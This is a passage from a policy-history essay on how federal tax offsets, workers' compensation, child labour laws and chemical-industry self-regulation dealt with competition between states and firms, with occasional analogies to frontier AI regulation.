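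Employers also had reasons to exaggerate the danger. The committee's advisory council of private citizens remarked that people "always raised" interstate competition against state laws that cost industry money. An employer who would oppose the tax even if every competitor paid it could still cite competition, because that sounds better than not wanting to pay. Douglas thought the cost was modest, estimating that a 4 percent payroll tax would come to about 0.9 percent of manufacturers' "sales value", though more in service trades. On that basis, a 3 percent tax would cost manufacturers about 0.7 percent, which could matter to a mill with thin margins but is hardly enough to make most factories move.

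Other causes delayed the laws, but none fully explains the delay. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, opposed unemployment insurance until November 1932, but bills kept failing after it changed sides. The Depression made legislators wary of new taxes on business, but they had also failed to act in the prosperous 1920s. Supporters disagreed about whether workers should contribute, and whether employers should share one fund or keep separate reserves. The committee blamed the length of these disputes on the lack of practical experience.

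Constitutional doubts mostly concerned federal action, so they help explain why Congress waited but not why 47 states did. Witte thought it very uncertain that Congress could constitutionally run a national programme, but he wrote that before the New Deal every advocate would have assumed the states could run their own.

Florida gave a better reason to take the fear seriously in the 1920s, when it abolished its inheritance taxes in the hope of attracting wealthy residents from other states, although a rich retiree can move more easily than a factory. Congress responded in 1926 by letting estates subtract state inheritance taxes from the federal estate tax, up to 80 percent of the federal bill. Then 36 states made material changes to their laws. The federal credit also gave the drafters of the 1935 act a model that the Supreme Court had already upheld.

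### The Massachusetts clause

Massachusetts legislators put their fear of competition into a statute. Their unemployment insurance law, enacted on 12 August 1935, was to take effect only if the federal bill became law or if eleven of 21 named states placed substantially equivalent burdens on their own employers. The list included nearby New Hampshire and Rhode Island, but also Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas, whose cotton mills competed with those of New England. (The official text of the court opinion that describes the clause, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 301* (1938), has "or" between the two conditions. The Social Security Administration's online copy has "and", which would have made the law much harder to trigger.)

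Massachusetts made a conditional commitment to join once enough of its competitors had acted. This suggests that the state faced a problem of trust rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some AI developers have since written the same kind of commitment into their safety policies.

However, the clause is stronger evidence that Massachusetts feared acting alone than that it was willing to. Both houses of Congress had approved the final federal bill by 9 August, and Roosevelt signed it on the 14th. Massachusetts therefore took little risk when it enacted its law on the 12th, and it never needed the clause's alternative condition, action by eleven other states.

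That route might not have worked anyway. If all 21 states had passed laws with the same clause, each could have gone on waiting for eleven others to start, because a law that has not taken effect places no burden on anyone. To avoid this, enough states would have had to start unconditionally, or the clauses would have had to count other states' conditional laws. By mid-August only two of the 21, New Hampshire and New York, had passed any law.

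### How the tax offset worked

The federal tax applied to employers of eight or more people, with exceptions for farm work, domestic service and some other jobs. It began at 1 percent of wages in 1936, rose to 2 percent in 1937 and reached 3 percent in 1938. An employer could subtract its payments to an approved state fund from its federal bill, up to 90 percent of the bill.

Take an employer with a payroll of $100,000 in 1938.

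1. The federal tax, before any credit, is 3 percent of $100,000, or $3,000.
2. If the state has no unemployment insurance law, the employer sends the whole $3,000 to the US Treasury. Congress can spend it on anything, and the state's unemployed workers have no claim to it.
3. If the state has an approved law with a 2.7 percent tax, the employer pays $2,700 into the state fund. The largest possible credit is 90 percent of $3,000, which is also $2,700, so the employer owes the Treasury the remaining $300.
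4. The employer pays $3,000 in total either way.

The state therefore saves its employers nothing by staying out, and it gives up $2,700 that could have gone to its own unemployed workers. The same calculation works for other rates, provided that the state charges every employer the same rate.

| State's choice | Paid to the state fund | Paid to the Treasury | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
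| No law | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 percent for everyone | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 2.7 percent for everyone | $2,700 | $300 | $3,000 |
| 4 percent for everyone | $4,000 | $300 | $4,300 |

A state can't save its employers money by running a cheap programme or none at all, because whatever they save on the state tax they owe to the Treasury. This protects states from being undercut by their neighbours only up to a state tax of 2.7 percent. To fund a more generous programme, a state must still charge its employers more than its neighbours do, as it would have before 1935.

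Witte pointed out that an ordinary federal grant, paid from general revenue, would give legislatures a reason to act but would leave employers untaxed in states that did not. Employers in the states that acted would therefore still be at a competitive disadvantage.

The Committee on Economic Security considered two other designs that would have removed the disadvantage. Most of its technical advisers and staff at first wanted a single national programme, but they could not agree on the details. Under the second plan, the federal government would collect the whole tax and return it to states with approved laws. The advisory council preferred this to the offset by nine votes to seven. The committee chose the offset because it did not want to dictate the contents of state laws. It also wanted each state programme to have its own revenue, so that benefits would not depend on Congress appropriating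 money every year.

In return for this freedom, states had to meet a few federal conditions. For example, a state had to deposit its contributions in a trust fund at the Treasury, spend the money only on benefits, and not deny benefits to people who refused jobs left vacant by a strike. Federal law set no minimum for the amount of benefits or the number of weeks they lasted. In his memorandum to the U.S. Senate committee, Douglas objected to the lack of minimums and doubted that federal officials would enforce even the existing conditions. Under the offset, officials could enforce them only by withdrawing the credit, which would make employers pay twice for their state government's violation.

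### How quickly the states followed

The Social Security Act passed the House by 371 votes to 33 and the Senate by 76 to 6. In *Steward Machine Co. vs. Davis*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo (1937) counted the states that had passed unemployment insurance laws. Four did so just before the act, two later in 1935, 28 in 1936 and eight in the first months of 1937. With Wisconsin, this made 43 of the 48 states by late May, and the remaining five passed laws later that year.

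The timing of the tax helps explain the rush to pass state laws in 1936. The federal board certified approved state laws on 31 December, and employers owed the first year's tax by 31 January 1937. If a state had no approved law by 31 December, its employers would get no credit for 1936. Most states acted before they knew whether the Supreme Court would uphold the tax.

The rapid adoption shows that the offset worked, but it does not prove that fear of competition had been the main obstacle. The offset removed the states' competitive disadvantage, but it also threatened each state with the loss of up to 90 percent of the tax that its employers would have to pay anyway. Even a legislature that disliked unemployment insurance therefore had a strong reason to enact it. The speed of adoption does not show how many states would have acted if Congress had only removed the disadvantage.

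### Steward Machine Co. v. Davis

The Charles C. Steward Machine Company, an Alabama manufacturer of mining machinery, paid the tax and sued to recover $46.14. Its lawyer argued that the tax was part of a plan to compel states to set up unemployment programmes, according to the transcript in Lone Dissent's *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937). The Supreme Court ruled five to four against the company on 24 May 1937.

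Cardozo, writing for the majority, noted that the number of unemployed people had often averaged more than ten million during the Depression. Between January 1933 and July 1936, the federal government committed $2.9 billion to emergency relief, about twice as much as state and local governments combined. He then argued that many states had held back from unemployment insurance because they feared a disadvantage against their neighbours. This fear had kept them from acting freely and left the federal government with a disproportionate share of relief costs. Congress could use a tax to protect the federal treasury and put the states on an equal footing.

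His evidence for the states' fear came mostly from House and Senate committee reports on the bill, which drew on the same advocates. The main exception was the Massachusetts clause, which he found revealing enough to describe in a footnote.

Cardozo replied that the company's coercion argument confused motive with compulsion. He reasoned that every tax rebate that depends on conduct tempts people to change what they do, and if temptation counted as coercion, hardly any choice would be free. Alabama had chosen to pass its law and was not complaining. It could repeal the law at any time and withdraw its deposits from the Treasury. The Court upheld Alabama's own unemployment law the same day, and Justice Harlan Stone wrote in that case that the law was not the product of federal coercion.

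The right to repeal gave states less freedom than this suggests. If Alabama had repealed its law, its employers would still have owed the full federal tax, and the money would have gone to Washington. A legislature would have needed a very strong objection to the programme to repeal it on those terms. The better defence of the offset is that states were already under pressure from one another not to act. Congress replaced that with pressure to act, and it left states considerable freedom to design their programmes.

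Justice James McReynolds thought the ruling opened the way for the "practical annihilation" of state independence. He objected to Congress influencing states through threats or "seductive favors". Much of his dissent quotes President Franklin Pierce's 1854 veto of a bill that would have given land to the states to support poor people with mental illness. Pierce warned that federal money would dry up local charity and leave the states begging for federal help. McReynolds did not answer the point about competition, which did not arise in Pierce's case because the land grant would not have put one state's employers at a cost disadvantage to another's.

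According to Wilson (2022), all four dissenters in *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, but their objections differed. Justice George Sutherland, joined by Willis Van Devanter, accepted that the tax and credit did not coerce the states, but objected to the control that the act gave federal officials over the administration of a state programme. Seven of the nine justices therefore accepted the offset itself.

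Cardozo stressed in the ruling that the credit rewarded states for doing something closely related to the purpose of the tax, since state benefits would reduce the need for federal relief. He expressly left open whether Congress could attach a tax to an unrelated demand, and he declined to fix the point at which pressure becomes compulsion. In 2012, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the Court found that Congress had passed that point by threatening to take away states' existing Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the programme.

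### Where competition returned

The offset equalised costs only while states charged all their employers the same rate. Many people wanted employers with few layoffs to pay less, a practice called experience rating, partly to encourage steady employment. The House version of the bill required one shared fund in each state, with equal rates for all employers, but the Senate restored the states' freedom to choose. The Committee on Economic Security had wanted every employer with a reduced rate to keep paying at least 1 percent into a shared fund, but Congress dropped that requirement.

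The final act gave these employers an additional credit. Suppose that a state charges its worst-rated employers 2.7 percent or more but charges an employer with few layoffs only 1 percent. On a payroll of $100,000, that employer pays the state $1,000. The Treasury credits it as though it had paid the state $2,700, so it owes only $300 in federal tax. Its total bill is $1,300. If the state charged every employer 1 percent, the bill would be $3,000. An employer with the same payroll and a state rate of zero would pay $300 in total.

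A state could not use this credit to cut every employer's tax to 1 percent, because the credit depended on the highest rate that any employer in the state faced. A state with a shared fund also needed at least three years of experience before it could offer the lower rates. After that, it could lower costs for most of its employers by keeping benefits and claims down, so states could again compete on cost within the range where the offset had prevented it.

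The taxable wage base, the part of each worker's annual pay that the tax covers, also limits the offset. The 1935 act taxed all pay, but in 1939 Congress limited the tax to the first $3,000. It has raised the limit only three times since, most recently to $7,000 in 1983. The federal rate is now 6 percent, or $420 per worker, and the normal maximum credit is 5.4 percent, or $378, which leaves $42 for the federal government. For a worker who earns $70,000, the credit equals 0.54 percent of pay, compared with 2.7 percent in 1938, so the offset now gives a state's tax on that worker about a fifth of the protection it gave at the start.

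State programmes differ widely as a result. In 2025 Florida taxed only the first $7,000 of pay, and its best-rated employers paid 0.1 percent of that, or $7 per worker. Washington State taxed the first $72,800. Florida paid unemployed workers at most $275 a week, and for only 12 weeks when the state's unemployment rate was low. Washington's weekly maximum was above $1,000, and workers could receive benefits for up to 26 weeks.

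Douglas had predicted unequal benefits in 1935, partly for a different reason. The committee's actuaries had estimated average unemployment from 1930 to 1933 at 34.3 percent in Michigan and 17 percent in Georgia. The same 3 percent tax would therefore pay for fewer weeks of benefits in Michigan, through no fault of its workers. Douglas wanted a national programme, or at least a national reserve to help the worst-hit states.

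Competition is probably one reason for today's low taxes and benefits, but the differences between states do not prove it. Employers lobby against higher taxes whether or not they have rivals in other states. Several states cut the duration of benefits after the 2008 recession emptied their funds. Washington State has kept an expensive programme for decades without cutting it to Florida's level, so a state can evidently resist the pressure to match cheaper ones.

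### The five conditions

Moving first in 1935 had a clear cost, a payroll tax of about 3 percent, though Douglas's estimate suggests that the tax had only a small effect on prices. Businesses could escape a state's tax fairly easily because it depended on where people worked. A mill in Georgia could sell to customers in Boston without paying anything to Massachusetts. This made a federal remedy much more useful than it would be for a rule tied to customers, such as the New York data law that Bores cited.

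Most of the direct benefit of unemployment insurance went to workers who lost their jobs, and some went to governments that would otherwise have paid for relief. Employers gained a little if the payments kept their customers spending in a slump, but much of that spending would have gone to other firms and other states. Employers therefore had little reason to provide the insurance voluntarily, and few did.

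A federal tax could reach nearly every rival that mattered, because the states feared competition from one another much more than from foreign producers. Britain and Germany, two of the main industrial competitors, already had compulsory unemployment insurance. The act exempted small employers and whole occupations such as farm work, but manufacturers could not easily switch to farming to avoid the tax.

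Financial compliance was easy to check because payrolls and tax payments are numbers, and the Bureau of Internal Revenue already collected taxes from businesses across the country. Congress could almost as easily have set a minimum weekly benefit and a minimum number of weeks, but it chose not to. A state could therefore offer very little on both points and still keep the credit for its employers.

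## Workers' compensation and child labour laws

Few states adopted unemployment insurance until Congress taxed their employers, but workers' compensation, an earlier form of social insurance that pays people who get hurt on the job, spread without that pressure. Most states adopted it between 1911 and 1920, even though employers were already complaining about competitors in neighbouring states. The history of child labour laws is more mixed. Nearly every state limited child labour before Congress did, but the limits varied, and it took reformers about twenty-five years to get a lasting federal law past the Supreme Court.

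### How workers' compensation spread

Before workers' compensation laws, an American hurt at work usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent. The employer could still avoid liability by showing that the worker had knowingly accepted the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker was partly to blame. Under workers' compensation, employers paid fixed benefits for accidents at work, whoever was at fault, and in exchange workers gave up the right to sue for negligence.

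Maryland and Montana passed early laws for miners, in 1902 and 1909, but courts struck them down. New York passed the first general law in 1910. According to *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), the legislatures of 43 states had passed one by 1920, including Missouri's, though voters there blocked the law until 1926. By 1930 only Arkansas, Florida, Mississippi and South Carolina had no law, and Mississippi had none until 1948. Without a federal mandate, most states acted quickly, but the last few were very slow. By contrast, the federal tax offset of 1935 brought all the remaining states into unemployment insurance in less than two and a half years.

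### Why employers agreed to it

Employers in 1910 were already paying for accidents, and the cost was rising unpredictably. State legislatures and courts had been weakening the three defences. The number of states with laws limiting them outside the railways rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911. Over the same period, the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts, excluding train accidents, rose from 154 to 490. In Washington State, the price of liability insurance for a new plant with every safety device rose from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll. Under workers' compensation, employers could expect to make larger payments on average but face fewer lawsuits and more predictable costs.

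Employers could also pass some of the cost on to workers through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor found that the wages of non-union coal miners fell enough to offset the whole increase in their expected benefits. Non-union lumber workers bore a large part of the cost, while union members in coal mining and construction bore much less. Even workers who paid for their benefits through lower wages could be better off, because they had struggled to buy enough accident insurance themselves. Insurers gained a new market, with workers' compensation premiums rising from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, nearly three times the liability business that Fishback and Kantor estimate they lost.

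These gains change the third of the five conditions, who gets the benefit. In the two-developer example, complying always cost a developer 7 more than skipping. If complying also saved it 8 in lawsuits, each developer would comply whatever its rival did, without being forced. The net cost of moving first, the first condition, would disappear too. Unemployment insurance offered employers no comparable saving, though they could escape it as easily as workers' compensation.

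Employers nevertheless objected that workers' compensation would put them at a disadvantage against rivals in neighbouring states. If that fear had held many states back, a state should have become more likely to pass a law after its neighbours did. Fishback and Kantor looked for this "contagion" in a statistical analysis of when each state adopted its law and found no evidence of it, though with only 48 states they could have missed a small effect. The result still weakens the 1935 testimony, because it shows that employers had made the same complaint about a law that most states went on to pass.

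A law limiting employers' defences raised the probability that a state would adopt workers' compensation in any given year by 7.9 percentage points. States with strong unions and large factories also adopted it sooner. In the states that acted before 1913, 29.5 percent of manufacturing workers were in establishments with more than 500 people, compared with 17.9 percent in those that acted after 1916. Fishback and Kantor suggest that large companies may have welcomed the law partly because it raised costs more for their smaller competitors. Critics of AI mandates warn of the same effect, though workers' compensation laws often exempted the smallest firms.

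### Why a law was still necessary

Even if employers and workers all expected to gain from the bargain, they could not rely on private contracts to make it, because courts generally refused to enforce them. A worker who signed away the right to sue before an accident could still sue afterward, and 28 states had written that rule into statute for at least some industries. Employers who set up private accident funds therefore risked paying both benefits and damages, since workers with weak cases would take the benefits and those with strong cases would sue. New Hampshire's first compensation law had the same flaw because it let workers choose between benefits and a lawsuit after the accident, and only 19 employers joined.

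State law was useful here because it made a private bargain enforceable, which it could do without binding competitors in other states. The antitrust problem that Felstead describes for AI labs is similar, since a government could remove a legal obstacle to cooperation without requiring anyone to cooperate.

After New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory law in 1911, most states let employers choose between workers' compensation and the old system. But employers who stayed with the old system lost all three defences. Like the tax offset, this kept participation formally voluntary but made staying out expensive.

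An industry can support a standard and still fight to keep it weak. Employers and unions agreed on the principle of workers' compensation but not on how much it should pay. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* reports that employers in dangerous industries managed to hold benefits down, while unions and the commissions that ran the programmes pushed them up.

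### Child labour and the complaint about lax states

Employers had less to gain from child labour laws. A mill that stopped hiring twelve-year-olds lost cheap workers, or believed it did, and most of the benefit went to the children. Even so, by 1910, 43 states had minimum ages and maximum hours for children in manufacturing. By 1918 every state had some kind of law, but North Carolina still let children work in factories at twelve. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) describes strong resistance in the South, which frustrated reformers' hopes for uniform state laws and led many to favour a federal law by the early 1900s.

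Congress passed the Keating-Owen Act on 1 September 1916. It prohibited the shipment across state lines of goods from any factory that had employed children under 14 in the previous thirty days. The same ban applied if the factory had employed 14- and 15-year-olds for more than eight hours a day or six days a week, or at night. The minimum age for mines and quarries was 16. The ban covered everything the factory made, so inspectors did not have to work out which goods a child had helped make.

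A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop enforcement of the federal child labour law. The government's defence, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), relied heavily on competition between states. Its lawyers argued that states had repeatedly repealed, defeated or postponed child labour laws, and that the sole reason, "valid or not", was manufacturers' claim that they could not compete with rivals in neighbouring states that had none.

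The lawyers saw much reason to think that child labour was not cheaper. But they argued that the belief that it was cheaper was enough, because manufacturers repeated it to legislators, who acted on it. This claim is weaker than it first appears, because if the belief was false, a strict state would have lost little business, and better information might have helped as much as a federal law.

The government also explained why a state with strict child labour laws could not protect itself by banning child-made goods. Even if the courts allowed such a ban, the state's manufacturers would still compete with those goods in every other state and in export markets. A rule tied to local customers does not protect a state's producers when they sell elsewhere.

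Justice William Day, writing for a five-to-four majority, accepted that state laws could put local businesses at a disadvantage but held that Congress had no power to equalise those conditions. Some states had minimum wages for women and others did not, he wrote, and this likewise gave Congress no right to bar businesses in states without them from interstate commerce. In his view the act regulated manufacturing, which was a matter for the states, and the goods themselves were harmless. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied in dissent that Congress had plainly regulated shipments between states, and that a valid regulation did not become invalid because it also influenced what states did within their borders.

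### From the child labour tax to the Fair Labor Standards Act

Congress tried again in 1919 with a 10 percent tax on the annual profits of companies that employed children below the Keating-Owen ages. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1922, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.*, by eight votes to one. Chief Justice William Howard Taft treated it as a penalty in the form of a tax, because a company owed a tenth of its profits whether it had knowingly employed one child or five hundred. Unlike the unemployment tax of 1935, the child labour tax fell only on companies that broke a federal rule.

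In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let it regulate the work of anyone under 18. The amendment needed 36 states to ratify it and got 28. This counts against the theory that states wanted strict laws and held back only because they feared other states would not follow. A federal law under the amendment could have bound all states at once, so a state with no other objection had good reason to ratify. Some legislators who disliked child labour may have disliked federal power more, and others probably wanted to keep child labour because it benefited local mills, farms or families. A federal law would force a state that wanted child labour to change its policy, rather than reassure it that other states would act too.

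The lasting federal law, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, prohibited interstate shipments from establishments that had recently used "oppressive child labor", which generally meant workers under 16, or under 18 in hazardous jobs. It also set a minimum wage, initially 25 cents an hour, and required overtime pay after 44 hours a week. Employers who wilfully broke the law faced fines of up to $10,000, and repeat offenders faced up to six months in prison.

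Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber manufacturer, challenged the act after being accused of breaking its wage, hours and record-keeping rules. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *United States v. Darby* (1941), overruling *Hammer*. Justice Harlan Stone's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) accepted that Congress could stop interstate commerce from spreading substandard labour conditions through competition. Stone did not examine how much business strict states had lost, because he considered the motive for regulating commerce a matter for Congress. The Court therefore allowed Congress to act on a fear of competition between states, without ruling on whether that fear is usually justified.

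### What reduced child labour

Most of the decline in child labour happened before the federal law passed. Between 1880 and 1930, the share of American children who worked fell from about 16 percent to about 3 percent among those aged 10 to 13, and from about 37 percent to about 11 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds. State laws multiplied over the same years, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the decline.

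In a 1999 article in *Explorations in Economic History*, Carolyn Moehling tested the effect of state minimum-age limits using the federal censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910. A minimum age of 14 in manufacturing should keep 13-year-olds out of factories without affecting 14-year-olds. Moehling measured how the difference between the two ages changed after states introduced a limit, then compared that change with the change in states without one. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

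Suppose, using invented numbers, that in states with a new limit the share of 13-year-olds at work falls from 12 to 7 percent and the share of 14-year-olds falls from 20 to 17 percent. The drop is 2 percentage points larger for the younger group. In states without a limit, suppose the younger group's share falls from 12 to 8 percent and the older group's again falls from 20 to 17 percent, so the drop is 1 point larger for the younger group. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between 2 points and 1 point, or 1 point, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have put it at 5 points. The method removes trends that affect all children in a state, such as rising wages, and differences between the two ages that are common to all states.

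Moehling found that the age limits had relatively little effect on what work children did, and concluded that the limits contributed little to the long-run decline in child labour. Many economic historians give more weight to machinery that replaced child workers, the arrival of immigrant adults, demand for more skilled labour and rising family incomes.

Moehling's result applies to the laws as states enforced them. The economist Kaushik Basu has argued that the failure was in enforcement, and a good deal of evidence supports him. States often chose inspectors for political reasons, and parents and employers lied about children's ages. Florence Kelley, the chief factory inspector of Illinois in the 1890s, reported that illegal child labour was increasing despite her prosecutions. Sonja Fagernäs (2012) found that between 1910 and 1930, states that combined child labour laws with compulsory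 birth registration had significantly less underage employment than states without registration. Birth certificates made it much easier to meet the fifth condition, that inspectors can check a standard. Marco Manacorda (2006) found that state laws reduced work by underage children between 1910 and 1920, a decade that Moehling's censuses do not cover.

The evidence therefore suggests that state laws contributed modestly to the decline in child labour, especially where inspectors could prove a child's age, and that economic change mattered more. A law that barely changed whom factories hired cannot have cost them much, so the number of states with child labour laws is weak evidence that states would accept a real competitive disadvantage. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 cannot have caused most of the decline, which had already happened by 1930, though it may have helped prevent a reversal.

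### Does competition between states justify a federal rule?

The advocates of 1916 and 1935 assumed that competition between states produced worse laws. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged that assumption for environmental law in a 1992 article. He restated the argument in four steps in a reply to his critics, *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997).

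He begins by comparing a state that competes for factories to a seller. The state sells the right to locate there, and in return a factory must, among other things, follow its pollution rules. People generally think competition between sellers is good for society, so anyone who thinks it is harmful in this market has to explain why.

His second step uses a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states compete for mobile investment because it raises local wages. Each state chooses a tax on that investment and an environmental standard. Competition drives the tax down to the cost of the public services that businesses use, such as police and fire protection. Each state then tightens its standard until the value of slightly cleaner air to residents equals the wages they give up for it. The resulting standards are also the best for the country, so there is no race to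 the bottom.

The result depends on how states tax business. Suppose a stricter standard gives residents cleaner air worth 10 and costs them 8 in wages. They should adopt it, and in the model they do. But if the state taxes businesses by more than it spends on them, it may also lose 3 in revenue when investment leaves. The stricter standard would then cost the state 11 for a benefit of 10, so it keeps the lax one. This leaves the country worse off, because another state would have collected the 3 in revenue. Revesz acknowledges that states will be too lax under these conditions, but says the evidence is mixed on whether they tax or subsidise business overall.

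Third, Revesz accepts that real states and companies sometimes have bargaining power, which the model leaves out. A company with market power can extract rules that are too lax, while a state with market power can impose rules that are too strict, which would call for a federal ceiling. He sees no general reason to expect rules to be too lax more often than too strict, and so no general case for federal minimum standards.

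Finally, he argues that a federal rule on one subject may only move the competition elsewhere. States that can no longer offer lax pollution rules can relax other rules instead, or cut taxes and leave public services short of money. Stopping the race completely would require federal control of every policy that matters to business.

The wage cuts that Fishback and Kantor found fit the second step well. If a coal miner's pay falls by the full cost of his accident benefits, he bears that cost himself, and the mine's labour costs are no higher than those of a competitor in a state without the law. Where unions or wage floors keep pay from falling, the employer bears more of the cost and has more reason to fear competition.

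Revesz still considers pollution that crosses state lines a compelling reason for federal action, because the state that permits it gains jobs while some of the harm falls on its neighbours. This reasoning matters a great deal for frontier AI, since a serious accident could hurt people far from the state that regulated the developer. Supporters of a federal AI law could use it without proving that states are racing to the bottom.

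He also warns that federal law can handle such spillovers badly. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how polluted the air in each area could be, and states could meet the limits by letting factories build taller chimneys that sent the smoke further away. The United States had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

### The replies and their evidence

Kirsten Engel, a law professor, offered the most direct evidence against Revesz. In a survey she published in 1997, nearly a third of state environmental regulators said their state had changed a standard because another state had a less stringent one. Somewhat fewer reported a change in response to a stricter standard. Engel also found that a substantial minority of states relaxed their rules to attract industry. She cited studies showing that environmental rules have only a small influence on where companies locate,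 and argued that when states weaken their rules, their residents lose clean air and gain almost no new business.

Revesz answered that even a small influence on where companies locate may be worth having, and that companies may also consider environmental rules when they decide where to expand. He added that relaxing a rule does harm only if the rule was not already too strict. These are fair objections to Engel's conclusion about welfare, but Revesz offers no evidence that the original rules were too strict. The survey remains good evidence that some states lower standards in response to competitors. Neither side measures how much these states lower their standards or whether residents end up worse off.

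Daniel Esty, another critic, attacked the last step of Revesz's argument. He thought it worthwhile to move competition from environmental policy, where harm can be irreversible and costs are hard to compare, to areas where voters can see more clearly what they are giving up. Revesz replied that uncertainty can make a race less harmful as well as more harmful, and that irreversible harm calls for caution at any level of government. Esty's argument is stronger in one respect. Moving competition from a rule that prevents irreversible damage to a tax that the next legislature can raise seems a real improvement, even if the competition is just as intense. But states later competed over unemployment tax rates, which gives Revesz some support.

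Peter Swire emphasised politics, noting that the case for leaving environmental protection to the national political process was especially persuasive around 1970, when many people thought the states had failed badly. In both the states and Washington, industry groups are usually better organised than the many people who each benefit a little from cleaner air, and Swire conceded that he had not shown in detail that the federal government handles this problem better.

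In the reply most relevant to child labour, Joshua Sarnoff argued that people care about conditions in other states even when no pollution reaches them, so a state that satisfies only its own residents may leave the country as a whole worse off. The government had made a similar point in *Hammer*, saying that buyers of child-made goods became unwilling parties to a practice they considered immoral. Revesz accepts this kind of reasoning for national parks and endangered species, and cites civil rights law as a case where Congress properly overrode a region's strong preferences. A federal ban on child labour can rest on the same reasoning, whether or not any mill ever moved to North Carolina to hire children.

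## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical and nuclear power industries each wrote their own safety standards after a disaster damaged public trust in the whole industry. For more than a decade, the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, required no outside audit and expelled nobody, and its members did no better on pollution than other chemical companies. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and puts heavy pressure on the owners of bad ones. INPO has a much better reputation than Responsible Care, though its effect is hard to separate from that of federal regulation.

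### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A company that cleaned up alone could therefore expect little credit. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

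The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) points out that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify how much pollution to cut. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

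The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a shared agreement.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Then, for each year and each branch of the industry, they predicted a plant's emissions from the size of its workforce and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Without this step, a comparison between a maker of industrial gases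 and a maker of synthetic fibres would mostly reflect the difference in their products.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped companies hide behind a common label and shifted public pressure onto those outside it.

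The slower improvement might also reflect the kind of company that joined. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

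Because companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow must already meet some of Responsible Care's requirements, so it is more likely to join. Membership applies to all of Dow's plants, and the New Jersey pressure should affect a Dow plant in Louisiana only through membership. Economists call such pressure an instrumental variable. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana, though that would tend to make membership look more effective than it was.

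Their sample covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals about four years of that decline. The exact size is uncertain because an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had different results. Most of its estimates showed no difference in pollution per employee, and several showed an increase in air pollution of 7 to 9 percent. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

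The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matches member plants with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

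A company's own interests may explain the contrast. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and stops production, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. This fits the third of the five conditions, which concerns who gets the benefit. The accident result is more relevant to frontier AI, where the main worry is a rare disaster. But an AI disaster could do far more damage to outsiders than to the developer.

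### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). By 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, which means the law now required much of what had been voluntary.

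The audits had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change in members' emissions relative to non-members'. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to the hope that auditors would fix the programme.

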